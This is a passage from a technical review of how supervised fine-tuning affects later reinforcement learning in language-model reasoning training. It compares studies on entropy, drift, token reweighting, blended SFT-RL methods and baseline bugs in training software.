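This table shows both 2025 findings. The three ordinary models rank in the same order before and after RL, and the best stays about 5 points ahead of the worst. But for every dataset, the skipping model starts with a lower pass@1 than the ordinary model and finishes with a higher one. Pass@16 before RL correctly predicts the final order of all six models, while pass@1 has a rank correlation of only 0.54 with that order. Malladi and colleagues also report that, in some settings, reward started lower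 for the skipping models but rose up to 2.5 times as fast early in RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise suggests pass@k as a low-compute way to tell whether RL will help checkpoints from early in pretraining.

A stronger supervised model does not always stay ahead after RL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, compared different versions of the SFT loss on logic puzzles. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version that scored best after SFT scored worst after RL. Ranking the SFT models by pass@k at large k did not always match their ranking after RL either.

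Pass@64 also reflected little of the difference between checkpoints in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026). Aphale and Liu fine-tuned two coding models on 5,000 problems, saved checkpoints after different numbers of passes through the data, and ran 400 steps of RL from each. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, increasing fine-tuning from 1 to 5.8 passes raised pass@1 from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered the best pass@10 during RL from 80.6% to 48.1%. Pass@64 before RL stayed between 90% and 93%. Entropy before RL was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

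The size of that fall is uncertain because Aphale and Liu measured it on only 40 problems, with 20 answers each. In a fuller evaluation with 128 answers per problem, pass@10 after RL was 59.7% for the checkpoint trained for one pass, 64.3% for 1.9 passes (the best result), and 55.3% for 5.8 passes. All five checkpoints scored lower after RL than before it, so this RL setup may have suited the model badly.

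Their other model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, behaved more like Nvidia's. Its four checkpoints started RL with a pass@1 between 35% and 41% and finished close together, in the same order as before. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference between the two models to the success rate. With groups of eight, more than half the groups give no signal once the success rate falls below 8.3%. The Qwen checkpoint with the most SFT fell to 2% during RL, while DeepSeek-Coder started far above the threshold.

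They also suggest monitoring entropy during RL and stopping a run if it has fallen by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Stopping at step 150 instead of step 400 saves 62.5% of that run's compute. However, they chose these limits using the same Qwen checkpoints. The rule would also have stopped the run from the checkpoint with 2.9 passes, which finished in the middle.

### Ten passes followed by short RL

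Yoshihara, Yamaguchi and Inoue (2025), in *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs*, recommend far more repetition than Kang and colleagues' results would suggest. They started with models that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's answers, and made ten passes over 7,900 hard problems with solutions. They then ran only 50 steps of GRPO, with a reward that favored correct answers and penalised long ones. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the results were:

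| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 9,590 | 46.7% | 10,602 |
| RL only | 60.9% | 7,255 | 41.8% | 8,246 |
| SFT only | 65.2% | 10,268 | 49.7% | 11,264 |
| SFT, then RL | 66.0% | 7,932 | 49.2% | 9,066 |

RL after SFT left accuracy on the AIME almost unchanged and made the answers 20% to 23% shorter. Without the extra SFT, RL shortened the answers but lowered accuracy. On the easier MATH-500, RL also raised accuracy, from 88.1% to 91.2%. The extra SFT was less useful for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which did best on the 2024 AIME with RL alone.

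Shorter answers save money every time someone uses the model, and for a popular model the savings could soon exceed the cost of training. But shorter answers aren't evidence that the extra SFT made RL cheaper. Yoshihara and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply after one pass and then recovered with further passes, so stopping early would have been a mistake if SFT were the only stage. However, the RL run was short and penalized length, so it was unlikely to reveal whether ten passes of SFT had reduced what a longer run could add.

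### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the SFT models became stronger. Nvidia's v7 model was trained on more examples than v5, including many more solutions to each problem. When Kang and colleagues trained Mistral on more examples, its scores before and after RL rose together, as Nvidia's did. The two scores failed to rise together mainly when the SFT gain came from repeated passes over the same data or from short traces. Liu and colleagues also made five or six passes over their data, but they didn't compare RL from checkpoints with different numbers of passes, so their results don't contradict Meta's about repetition.

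Most experiments that vary only the amount of SFT show that there can be too much. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained models to navigate software screens and started RL after one to five passes of SFT. The one-pass model began with the lowest reward but learned faster and finished with the highest. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), checkpoints with 2 and 32 passes of SFT scored 15.2% and 15.8% on MATH-500 before RL, but the 32-pass checkpoint gained much less from RL. Too little SFT can also hurt. Cheng and colleagues started RL from four checkpoints of their model with separate skills, saved after 1,000 to 4,000 SFT steps. The earliest checkpoint generalized poorly after RL, and results peaked at around 3,000 steps.

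The benefit of more SFT data can also depend on the base model. Kang and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen3-4B on examples from Nvidia's dataset. Adding more examples improved Mistral's final score but not Qwen3-4B's. SFT scores also matter less if the base model can already solve many of the problems, as in Misra and colleagues' GSM8K experiments.

By contrast, the model with SFT kept its lead in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study with preregistered main tests. On the hard tasks, SFT raised the average reward from 0.309 to 0.828, and 60 steps of RL then raised it only to 0.830. The same RL without SFT reached 0.325. This left the base model about 0.5 behind, and it would have needed far longer or much more effective RL to catch up.

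The length of RL training could also explain part of the gap between the Nvidia and Meta results. Kang and colleagues limited answers to about 8,000 tokens throughout. Nvidia's first stage had the same limit. About 30% of answers exceeded it at the start, and the v7 model's AIME 2025 score fell from 48.4% to 44.6% over 1,200 steps. If Nvidia's researchers had stopped there, they might have concluded that their best SFT model was a poor starting point for RL. But the model had learned to reason in fewer tokens, and its score rose to 56.7% in the next stage. When they skipped the first stage, the model reached only 51.8%.

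## How supervised training can make later reinforcement learning less effective

A model can get better at a task during SFT and still become harder to improve with RL. Researchers have suggested that SFT may make the model's answers too similar, move the model too far from its base version, train it on steps it wouldn't take by itself, or teach it to imitate the wording of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully. One SFT run can do all of these, so it is hard to tell which matters most.

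### A model that knows two methods

Suppose a base model uses algebra 80% of the time and geometry 20% of the time on a certain type of maths problem, and both methods work. SFT on traces that all use one method would do little harm on these problems, but it would make later RL less effective on problems that only the other method can solve, because RL can't reinforce a method that the model no longer uses.

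Entropy measures how much variety is left. To measure how far the model has moved, researchers usually use the KL divergence, here called drift:

drift = average of log(new probability / base probability), over the new model's answers

The two measures are related. *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* (2026) splits drift into two parts:

drift = cross-entropy − entropy

Cross-entropy here is the average of −log(base probability) over the new model's answers. It is high when the new model favors answers that the base model rarely gave. The table applies these measures to the invented base model and to three versions of it trained on different traces:

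| SFT traces | Algebra, geometry after SFT | Entropy | Drift | Groups of eight that try algebra | Groups of eight that try geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 80%, 20% | 0.72 bits | 0 bits | over 99.9% | 83% |
| All algebra | 99%, 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.26 bits | over 99.9% | 8% |
| All geometry | 1%, 99% | 0.08 bits | 2.22 bits | 8% | over 99.9% |
| Mostly geometry | 20%, 80% | 0.72 bits | 1.20 bits | 83% | over 99.9% |

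The all-algebra and all-geometry models have the same entropy but very different drift. The mostly-geometry model has drifted considerably without losing entropy, and it still uses both methods often enough for RL to reinforce either. Entropy and drift are seldom this separate in real models. In the fine-tuning runs in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, entropy changed more than cross-entropy did, so much of the measured drift was a change in entropy.

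### Loss of variety

When a model's answers are nearly identical, GRPO has little to compare. Aphale and Liu express the amount of contrast as the expected variance of the rewards in a group of g rollouts:

expected variance = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

With groups of eight, the average reward variance within a group is 0.22 at a success rate of 50% and 0.017 at a success rate of 2%. At 2%, all eight rewards are the same in 85% of groups.

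Increasing SFT on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 1 pass over the data to 5.8 lowered the entropy of the first token of its answers by 47%. RL then widened the difference between the two checkpoints. On a small set of test prompts, the one-pass checkpoint's entropy was 4.3 times that of the 5.8-pass checkpoint at step 10 and 12.3 times at step 400. In one set of runs, the 5.8-pass checkpoint reached its best pass@10 earlier, at step 50 rather than step 250, but that score was 52.7%, compared with 82.4% for the one-pass checkpoint.

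Aphale and Liu describe a cycle in which low entropy makes answers alike, identical rewards stop the learning, and the model deteriorates further. The cycle explains why the 5.8-pass checkpoint didn't recover after its success rate had fallen to 2%, but it explains the fall itself less convincingly. The checkpoint began RL with a success rate of 18.7%, at which about 81% of groups would provide a learning signal if all the problems were equally hard. A lack of signal should also leave a model roughly unchanged. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the training software and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, made the model worse, but they didn't test this.

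Low entropy also did no visible harm to a stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its entropy fell by 54% over the same range of SFT, but every checkpoint improved slightly during RL, probably because the model's success rate was much higher than Qwen's.

Liu and colleagues compared 2 and 32 passes of SFT on a 4-billion-parameter model and found an 87% fall in entropy. They also measured the gradients, which RL uses to adjust the parameters. The 32-pass checkpoint had larger gradients than the 2-pass checkpoint throughout RL, even though its parameters moved less and its reward rose less. This suggests that RL did not fail for lack of contrast, which should have made the gradients small. One possible explanation is that the gradients pointed in different directions from step to step and partly canceled out.

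The loss of variety extends beyond the training problems. In *Light-IF*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025) used a cold start of about 2,000 examples to prepare models for RL on complicated instructions. Entropy also fell on examples the models had not trained on, and they report that this hurt the later RL.

### Drift from the base model

SFT can move a checkpoint too far from the base model before the usual signs of overfitting appear. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, call this distributional forgetting and say it explains why the SFT checkpoint with the best score is often not the best one for RL. Hangzhan Jin and colleagues, in work listed by the Montreal research institute Mila, found that scores on unfamiliar tasks peak early in SFT and then decline, and that neither training loss nor test loss identified the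 best checkpoint. This finding is a reason for caution about Ding and colleagues' recommendation to use held-out loss alone to decide when to stop.

The most careful measurements of drift come from studies of forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. In the new task, any even digit was a correct label for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an image of an odd one. Many different labelings were perfectly accurate, just as the problems in the example above can be solved in two ways. SFT used one arbitrary set of correct labels, while RL rewarded any correct label. When the two versions were equally accurate on digits, the SFT version had forgotten more about clothing than the RL version.

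On the digit task, drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting when the researchers averaged it over the base model's answers, and 93% when they averaged it over the new model's. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In language models, drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues then identified the set of correct labels closest to what the base model was already likely to output. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so the harm came from the choice of labels, not from SFT itself. In a separate test on science questions, training the model on its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also links reduced forgetting to training on the model's own outputs.

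However, forgetting old skills is a different problem from responding poorly to later RL, and *RL's Razor* tests only for forgetting. RL might need a forgotten skill, like algebra in the all-geometry model, and it doesn't necessarily bring forgotten skills back. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long maths traces, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 54.4%. After RL on maths problems, the score was 53.9%.

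### Steps the model would not take itself

SFT trains the model to continue from the teacher's partial solutions, but during RL the model has to continue from its own. Zhang and colleagues, who compared SFT losses on logic puzzles, attribute the changes in ranking after RL to this mismatch.

Suppose the all-geometry traces come from a strong teacher that usually draws a helpful extra line and then applies the right theorem. SFT quickly teaches the student to start with geometry, but the student may still rarely draw the extra line. It would then start most solutions with a method it usually can't finish, and would have nearly stopped using the algebra that it could finish. Measuring entropy or drift in the choice of method would not show that its geometry usually fails.

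SFT still helped in these experiments despite the mismatch. On a second collection of puzzles, Qwen3-8B scored 15.0% after RL alone and 53.3% after ordinary SFT followed by the same RL. Correcting the mismatch raised the score to 61.7%. The choice of SFT data and loss mattered, but much less than whether the model received SFT at all.

### Imitated self-correction

Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me double-check". A model can learn to write them without checking anything. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, call the result pseudo reasoning, and argue that it gets in the way of RL. They worked with models that answer maths questions about images, and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks:

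| Starting model | After RL alone | After SFT on 25,000 traces, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, base | 30.7% | 25.7% |

When a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was trained on 10,000 SFT examples before RL, its reward started at about 0.20, compared with 0.05 without SFT. But the model trained with RL alone soon overtook it and finished at about 0.5, while the SFT model finished at about 0.35. SFT would have saved RL steps for a developer with a very low reward target, but it would have made a higher target unreachable within that run.

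The evidence that imitated self-correction caused this is weak. Chen and colleagues removed traces with self-correcting phrases from their main SFT dataset. Before RL, SFT on 25,000 traces without the phrases lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 31.8% to 21.6%. SFT on 55,000 traces with them lowered it by almost the same amount, to 21.3%.

A mismatch between the traces and the student's task is at least as good an explanation. DeepSeek-R1, which can't see images, wrote the traces from captions, and another model then removed the references to captions. The student was therefore given pictures but trained on reasoning about text descriptions. For the smaller datasets, the researchers also selected the traces that similar models predicted least accurately, which probably increased the mismatch. Yu and colleagues found that SFT before RL helped most of the Qwen image models they tested, so SFT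 on images isn't harmful in general. In the journal version of their paper, Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT can help models that struggle to follow reasoning instructions, but that these models need only a minimal amount of data.

### Stopping when variety peaks

The simplest fix is to start reinforcement learning from a different SFT checkpoint. Li and colleagues stop SFT when the model's answers are most varied, instead of when its accuracy is highest. They measure variety by entropy and by self-BLEU, a score of how much the answers overlap in wording.

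Variety can peak during SFT even though the training eventually reduces it. In the example with two methods, the model's probability of using algebra falls from 80% to 1% as it learns from geometry traces. Entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit when that probability reaches 50%, then drops to 0.08 bits. At the peak, the model has learned the new method without giving up the old one, and drift is only 0.32 bits.

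Li and colleagues also propose a loss, AESL, that applies the same idea to individual tokens and short sequences, so training can ease off on some parts of a trace before others. They report a higher final score on maths benchmarks. Measuring variety requires generating some answers at each checkpoint, which takes little compute compared with RL, and stopping early saves some SFT compute.

### Limiting each update

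Proximal SFT borrows a safeguard from RL. Zhu and colleagues keep a recent copy of the model and compare the two models' probabilities for each token in the trace:

ratio = current probability / probability in the recent copy

The current model stops learning from a token once the token's probability reaches 1.28 times the probability the copy gives it. If the copy gives a token 10%, learning from that token stops at 12.8% until the software replaces the copy with a newer one. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 22.5% when the software replaced the copy every four steps and 13.0% when the original model remained the copy throughout. The limit most often affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so the model gradually picked up the habit of using them.

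| Model and tests | Ordinary SFT, before and after RL | Proximal SFT, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, maths | 48.0%, 52.4% | 47.0%, 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, other subjects | 57.9%, 59.9% | 61.3%, 64.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, maths | 36.8%, 40.5% | 35.9%, 41.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, other subjects | 50.5%, 53.2% | 59.3%, 62.0% |

The gain in maths after RL is about a point, and most of the benefit is in other subjects. Zhu and colleagues say the maths results improve slowly at the start of RL, then catch up rapidly. They don't report needing fewer steps, and a developer who could run RL only briefly might get a better maths score from ordinary SFT.

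Proximal SFT also takes more compute. For Qwen, the chosen checkpoint came after 1,300 steps, compared with 700 for ordinary SFT. Proximal SFT also needs another forward pass to get the copy's probabilities, which raises the compute for the same number of tokens from 6ND to 8ND. If the steps were the same size, the SFT stage took about two and a half times as much compute in total.

*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (2026) supports the same approach on agent tasks. Limiting how much the model learns from tokens to which it assigns low probability reduced forgetting by 11.5% and improved performance after RL by 7.1%.

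*Light-IF* does nearly the opposite. Wang and colleagues train only on selected tokens, favoring those the model found unlikely, because these carry new information. They leave out tokens where the model is unsure between several continuations, to keep its entropy up. Researchers therefore agree that some tokens in a trace do more harm than others, but disagree about how to treat the surprising ones.

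### Reweighting the traces

Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called PEAR in February 2026 to deal with mismatch directly. It multiplies each token's loss by a weight that depends on how plausible the student finds the rest of the trace. For each token, the software first calculates

ratio = student's probability / teacher's probability

The standard version of PEAR weights each token by the product of the ratios of all the tokens after it. Suppose a trace has three steps, treated here as single tokens: choosing geometry, drawing the line and applying the theorem. The teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 to drawing the line and 0.8 to applying the theorem, while the student assigns 0.1 and 0.4. Dividing the student's probabilities by the teacher's gives ratios of 0.11 and 0.5. The weight on choosing geometry is therefore 0.11 × 0.5, or about 0.06. The weight on drawing the line is 0.5,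 and the weight on applying the theorem is 1 because no tokens follow it. The student still learns how to finish a geometric solution, but training does little to make it choose geometry until it can finish one.

A product of thousands of ratios can become extremely large or small, so Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35. A single unlikely token then has little effect, while a long implausible stretch still has a large one. They also slightly discount the weights of early tokens. A second version makes training more stable by giving all the tokens in a block the same weight, based on the ratios after that block. A third gives every token in the trace the same weight, the product of all the trace's ratios. After RL, all three versions did better than ordinary SFT.

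The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after the same amount of RL:

| Starting model | Ordinary SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35% | 41% |

PEAR's largest gain was on DeepSeek's distilled model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on R1's answers. After another round of ordinary SFT and RL, the distilled model scored half as high as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The new traces, written by Qwen3-8B, probably damaged skills the distilled model already had, and PEAR may have helped mainly by limiting that damage. The gains for the other models were 4 to 6 points.

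The look-ahead seems to be the important part of the method, because when the researchers weighted each token only by its own ratio, Qwen3-8B scored 30% after RL, lower than it did with ordinary SFT.

Zhang and colleagues report higher scores for a fixed amount of RL but don't measure how many RL steps PEAR could save. The extra compute PEAR needs depends on whether the teacher is an open model. If it is, the software can record the teacher's probabilities as the traces are generated. If not, another model can process the traces to approximate those probabilities. In a test on logic puzzles with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, a 32-billion-parameter substitute worked about as well as the real teacher on pass@1. By the FLOP rules used earlier, processing the traces with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about six times as much compute as one SFT pass for a student of that size, but only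 1.3 times as much as one for an 8-billion-parameter student.

### Restoring an over-trained checkpoint

Rejuvenation, a method Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, repairs the model after SFT instead of changing the SFT loss. It first averages the parameters of the over-trained model and the base model. It then finds the tokens where SFT changed the model's entropy most, estimates which neurons contributed most to the model's predictions at those tokens, and resets those neurons to their base-model values.

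The scores below give equal weight to an average over five maths benchmarks and an average over three benchmarks in other subjects.

| Checkpoint | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of SFT | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| 32 passes of SFT | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 32 passes, averaged with the base model | | 17.0% |
| 32 passes, averaged and reset | 5.4% | 17.5% |

Averaging alone produced most of the recovery. The repaired model gained 12.1 points from RL, compared with 4.9 for the unrepaired one, but it started from a lower score, and nearly two-thirds of its extra gain only made up that difference. Liu and colleagues report no saving in RL steps.

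Averaging two sets of parameters takes almost no compute, and finding the neurons requires only passes over a small set of examples. But the 2-pass checkpoint used a sixteenth of the SFT compute and did almost as well after RL, scoring slightly higher on maths alone (20.0% against 19.7%). The method is therefore most useful to someone who has been given an over-trained model and can get its base model.

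### Separating low entropy from drift

Most of these repairs change both entropy and drift. Averaging a model with its base model, for example, restores entropy and reduces its drift, so its success doesn't show whether low entropy or drift had made RL less effective. Resetting neurons has the same problem.

Aphale and Liu tried to raise entropy by itself with label smoothing, a variant of SFT that trains the model to give 90% of the probability to the token in the trace and spread the rest over the whole vocabulary. Label smoothing raised the 5.8-pass checkpoint's pass@1 before RL from 18.7% to 60.0%. At that success rate, 98% of groups would be useful if the problems were equally hard. But the best pass@10 during RL was 21.4%, the lowest in the study.

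Aphale and Liu conclude that RL needs entropy but that entropy alone isn't enough. In the example with two methods, label smoothing would add a little probability to every possible opening, most of them useless, instead of bringing back algebra. But this doesn't fully explain the result. On the same problems, a model's pass@10 can't be lower than its pass@1, so this model must have lost most of its accuracy before the first evaluation at step 50. A single run can't easily rule out a problem with the RL setup.

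The researchers also tried penalizing drift during RL, using only one penalty strength. This lowered the best pass@10 from 82.4% to 68.4% for the one-pass checkpoint and from 52.7% to 46.1% for the 5.8-pass checkpoint. But such a penalty normally keeps the model close to the checkpoint where RL began, so it would preserve any drift that SFT had already caused.

PEAR provides some evidence against drift as a general explanation, and suggests that the direction in which SFT moves a model may matter more than the distance. Zhang and colleagues compared PEAR with SFT that penalized movement away from the base model. Stronger penalties kept the model closer to the base, but could make the SFT updates less aligned with the direction of later RL updates. PEAR's updates were more aligned with that direction, and the model also did better after RL.

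A cleaner test would start RL from two checkpoints with the same entropy and accuracy but different drift, like the all-algebra and all-geometry models. Researchers could try to make such checkpoints by training one copy of a model on its own correct answers and another on a different model's answers, stopping both at the same entropy. If both then improved at the same rate on a mixed set of problems, that would be evidence against drift as the cause.

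## Running the stages in sequence or blending them

If SFT can make later RL less effective, one option is to combine the two. In 2025, several research groups proposed methods that do this in a single run, so the model learns from worked examples and its own attempts at the same time. Their papers reported higher scores than SFT followed by RL, and some also reported lower costs. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues found that software bugs had weakened the SFT models in several of these comparisons. With the bugs fixed, running the stages in sequence gave better maths scores than any of the five blended methods they considered.

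### Why researchers tried to merge the stages

RL alone wastes compute on problems that the model never solves. SFT can teach the model something about those problems immediately, but it doesn't use the model's own attempts, so it can't show which of the model's existing methods work.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with RL, for 120 steps each. They sorted 1,000 test questions by how often the original model had solved them in eight attempts. RL did better on questions the original model had solved at least three times, and SFT did better on those it had never solved. After SFT, the model failed some questions it had previously answered correctly.

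Researchers also hoped that blending would help models generalize, since SFT has a reputation for teaching them to memorize. That reputation may be partly due to the data used. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize better than RL when the dataset is carefully mixed and draws on as many generated answers as RL would use.

The simplest way to blend the stages is to add the SFT and RL losses. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this gave an average of 40.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for RL alone. In a preliminary comparison, however, *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that adding the losses worked better than either RL alone or SFT followed by RL. Most of the proposed methods control how much the model imitates, and when.

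### LUFFY: an expert trace among the rollouts

Yan and colleagues call their method LUFFY. For each problem, the model writes seven rollouts, and the software adds a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 to make a group of eight. It then scores each answer against the whole group:

advantage = reward − mean reward of the seven rollouts and the expert trace

The experiments leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all seven rollouts fail, the mean is 0.125, so the expert trace gets an advantage of 0.875 and each rollout gets −0.125. In that case, the model learns mostly by imitation. If six of the seven succeed, the trace gets only 0.125, the same as each correct rollout, and the wrong rollout gets −0.875. A group gives no signal only when all seven rollouts are correct. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, almost every group now gives a signal, compared with about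 8% of groups in ordinary GRPO.

The trace needs different treatment from the rollouts because another model wrote it. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, the current model's probability of the token divided by the probability that the writer gave it. Public datasets don't include R1's probabilities, so LUFFY sets them to 1, and the ratio becomes the model's own probability, p. But then the push toward each expert token is proportional to p, and the model learns very little from the unfamiliar steps it most needs. Yan and colleagues fix this by replacing p with a shaped version:

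shaped ratio = p / (p + 0.1)

The strength of the push becomes 0.1p / (p + 0.1)². The table compares this with SFT, before multiplying by the advantage:

| Model's probability of the expert's token | SFT | Without shaping | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

LUFFY makes its largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns a probability of about 10%. Without this shaping, scores rose quickly at first, but entropy collapsed and the model's final scores were level with those of ordinary RL. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which includes an independent reproduction of LUFFY, also sets the shaping constant to 0.1, after comparing it with 0.01 and 0.2.

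LUFFY averaged 50.1% on the six maths benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for SFT followed by RL. When Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on harder problems, the reward from RL alone fell to zero, while LUFFY's kept rising.

### SRFT: both losses, weighted by entropy

Fu and colleagues argue that a separate SFT stage moves the model too far. They tracked models during training by comparing their token probabilities with those of three reference models. SFT took the model a long way from its base version, and RL afterwards brought it partly back. Their method, SRFT, applies both kinds of training at every step:

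loss = 0.5e^(−H) × SFT loss on the expert trace + RL loss on the expert trace + 0.1e^H × SFT loss on correct rollouts − SFT loss on wrong rollouts

H is the model's current entropy. The RL loss on the trace works much as it does in LUFFY. If entropy rises from 0.2 to 1, the weight on imitating the expert falls from 0.41 to 0.18, while the weight on the model's own successes rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The lower imitation weight means that text unlike its own disturbs an uncertain model less. When the model's entropy is low, the smaller weight on its own successes pushes it less to repeat itself.

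SRFT averaged 59.1% on five maths benchmarks. Fixing the first weight at 1 lowered the average to 55.1%, and fixing the second at 1 lowered it to 56.2%. But in the original method the first weight never exceeds 0.5, and the second is usually far below 1. The test therefore doesn't show whether the weights need to follow entropy or just need to be small.

### HPT: imitate only after failure

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, start from a single objective that covers both stages:

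objective = average reward − μ × distance from the expert's answers

A larger μ means more imitation. Hybrid Post-Training (HPT, also called UPT), developed by Lv and colleagues, replaces this fixed balance with a choice between imitation and reinforcement learning on each problem. The model writes eight rollouts. If none is correct, HPT discards them and applies the ordinary SFT loss to an expert trace. If at least one is correct, it ignores the trace and applies a version of GRPO. Lv and colleagues raised the threshold for Llama-3.1-8B, so that model imitated the expert whenever two or fewer rollouts were correct.

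The switch makes the amount of imitation depend on the model's ability. For problems that the model solves 1% of the time, 92% of groups lead to imitation. That share falls to 43% at a solve rate of 10%, and to nearly zero at 50%.

The failed rollouts still take compute. If rollouts and traces have the same length, generating eight rollouts takes 16ND and training on the trace takes 6ND, or 22ND in total. A separate SFT stage would teach the same trace for 6ND. HPT therefore uses much more compute than separate SFT while the model is still weak. Most of the compute it could save comes later, when it can focus imitation on the problems that remain unsolved.

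On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HPT averaged 52.7%, against 46.5% for SFT followed by GRPO. Tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model suggest that the complicated ways of learning from traces are unnecessary. The model averaged 41.9% with ordinary SFT after failures, 38.1% with LUFFY's loss instead, and 40.3% with a mixture of the two. Imitating more often also lowered the score, to about 39%.

### ReLIFT and BRIDGE

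ReLIFT, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, also uses imitation only on problems the model fails to solve, but it collects these problems until there are enough for a batch. It then runs one SFT step on their solutions and returns to RL. When Ma and colleagues instead ran an SFT step after every RL step, training collapsed. ReLIFT used about 8,600 traces instead of 46,000. If people have to check the traces, checking them would cost about $7,200 instead of $38,000 at the rate assumed earlier.

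In *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) present BRIDGE, a method meant to learn which imitation is useful. They add an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to the model. They train one copy of the main parameters on a weighted sum of the SFT and RL objectives and a second on RL alone. They then adjust the adapter to fit the expert traces while increasing the first copy's reward advantage over the second. BRIDGE had the highest average score on all three models they tested, and they report that it took less time than SFT followed by RL.

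### Two bugs in the baseline

The case for blending SFT and RL depended on comparisons with running them in sequence, but Limozin and colleagues traced much of the reported advantage to faults in the SFT runs.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A batch of 64 long traces may not fit in a chip's memory, so the software processes it in smaller pieces and adds up the adjustments before it changes the model. When developers moved part of this work to the computer's main processor to save memory, only the adjustments from the first piece arrived, so the model learned from only some of the examples the chips had processed. A code change in September 2024 had introduced the bug, and training continued without an error message.

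The other bug was that the software averaged the loss within each piece of the batch and then averaged those averages, even when the pieces had different numbers of tokens. If one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 with an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1. The faulty calculation gives 1.5 because each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as one in the long piece.

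With both bugs, SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% on five maths benchmarks and one general benchmark. Fixing only the averaging bug raised this to 49.1%, and fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4%. Fixing both raised it to 54.0%, close to the 53.8% that Limozin and colleagues got from verl, a separate training framework. The blended methods ran in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug had lowered the scores of only the models they were compared with.

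SRFT's comparison had a different weakness. Fu and colleagues trained their SFT model with one-tenth the learning rate and twice the batch size of LUFFY's baseline. When Limozin and colleagues copied these settings, SFT averaged 48.3% instead of 53.8%. The cause is less certain for ReLIFT and HPT, because their papers don't give the full SFT settings.

The repair is also, in effect, a test of how much a good supervised stage helps. The faulty and corrected runs used the same traces and nearly the same compute, but RL from the corrected model started with a higher reward and finished with a higher score.

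### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning followed by 500 steps of RL, and compared this sequence with five blended methods trained on the same 46,000 traces. One of the five, Prefix-RFT, has the model continue from the opening of an expert trace.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six maths tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three other tests | Llama-3.1-8B, five maths tests |
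|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT then RL, corrected | 57.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 62.5% | 16.2% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 59.0% | 21.5% |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 58.4% | 17.0% |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8% | 56.2% | 15.6% |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3% | 58.0% | 14.4% |

SFT followed by RL beat the best blended method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. SRFT, a blended method, kept a lead on the tests outside maths. On Llama, SFT alone beat every blended method by more than 12 points.

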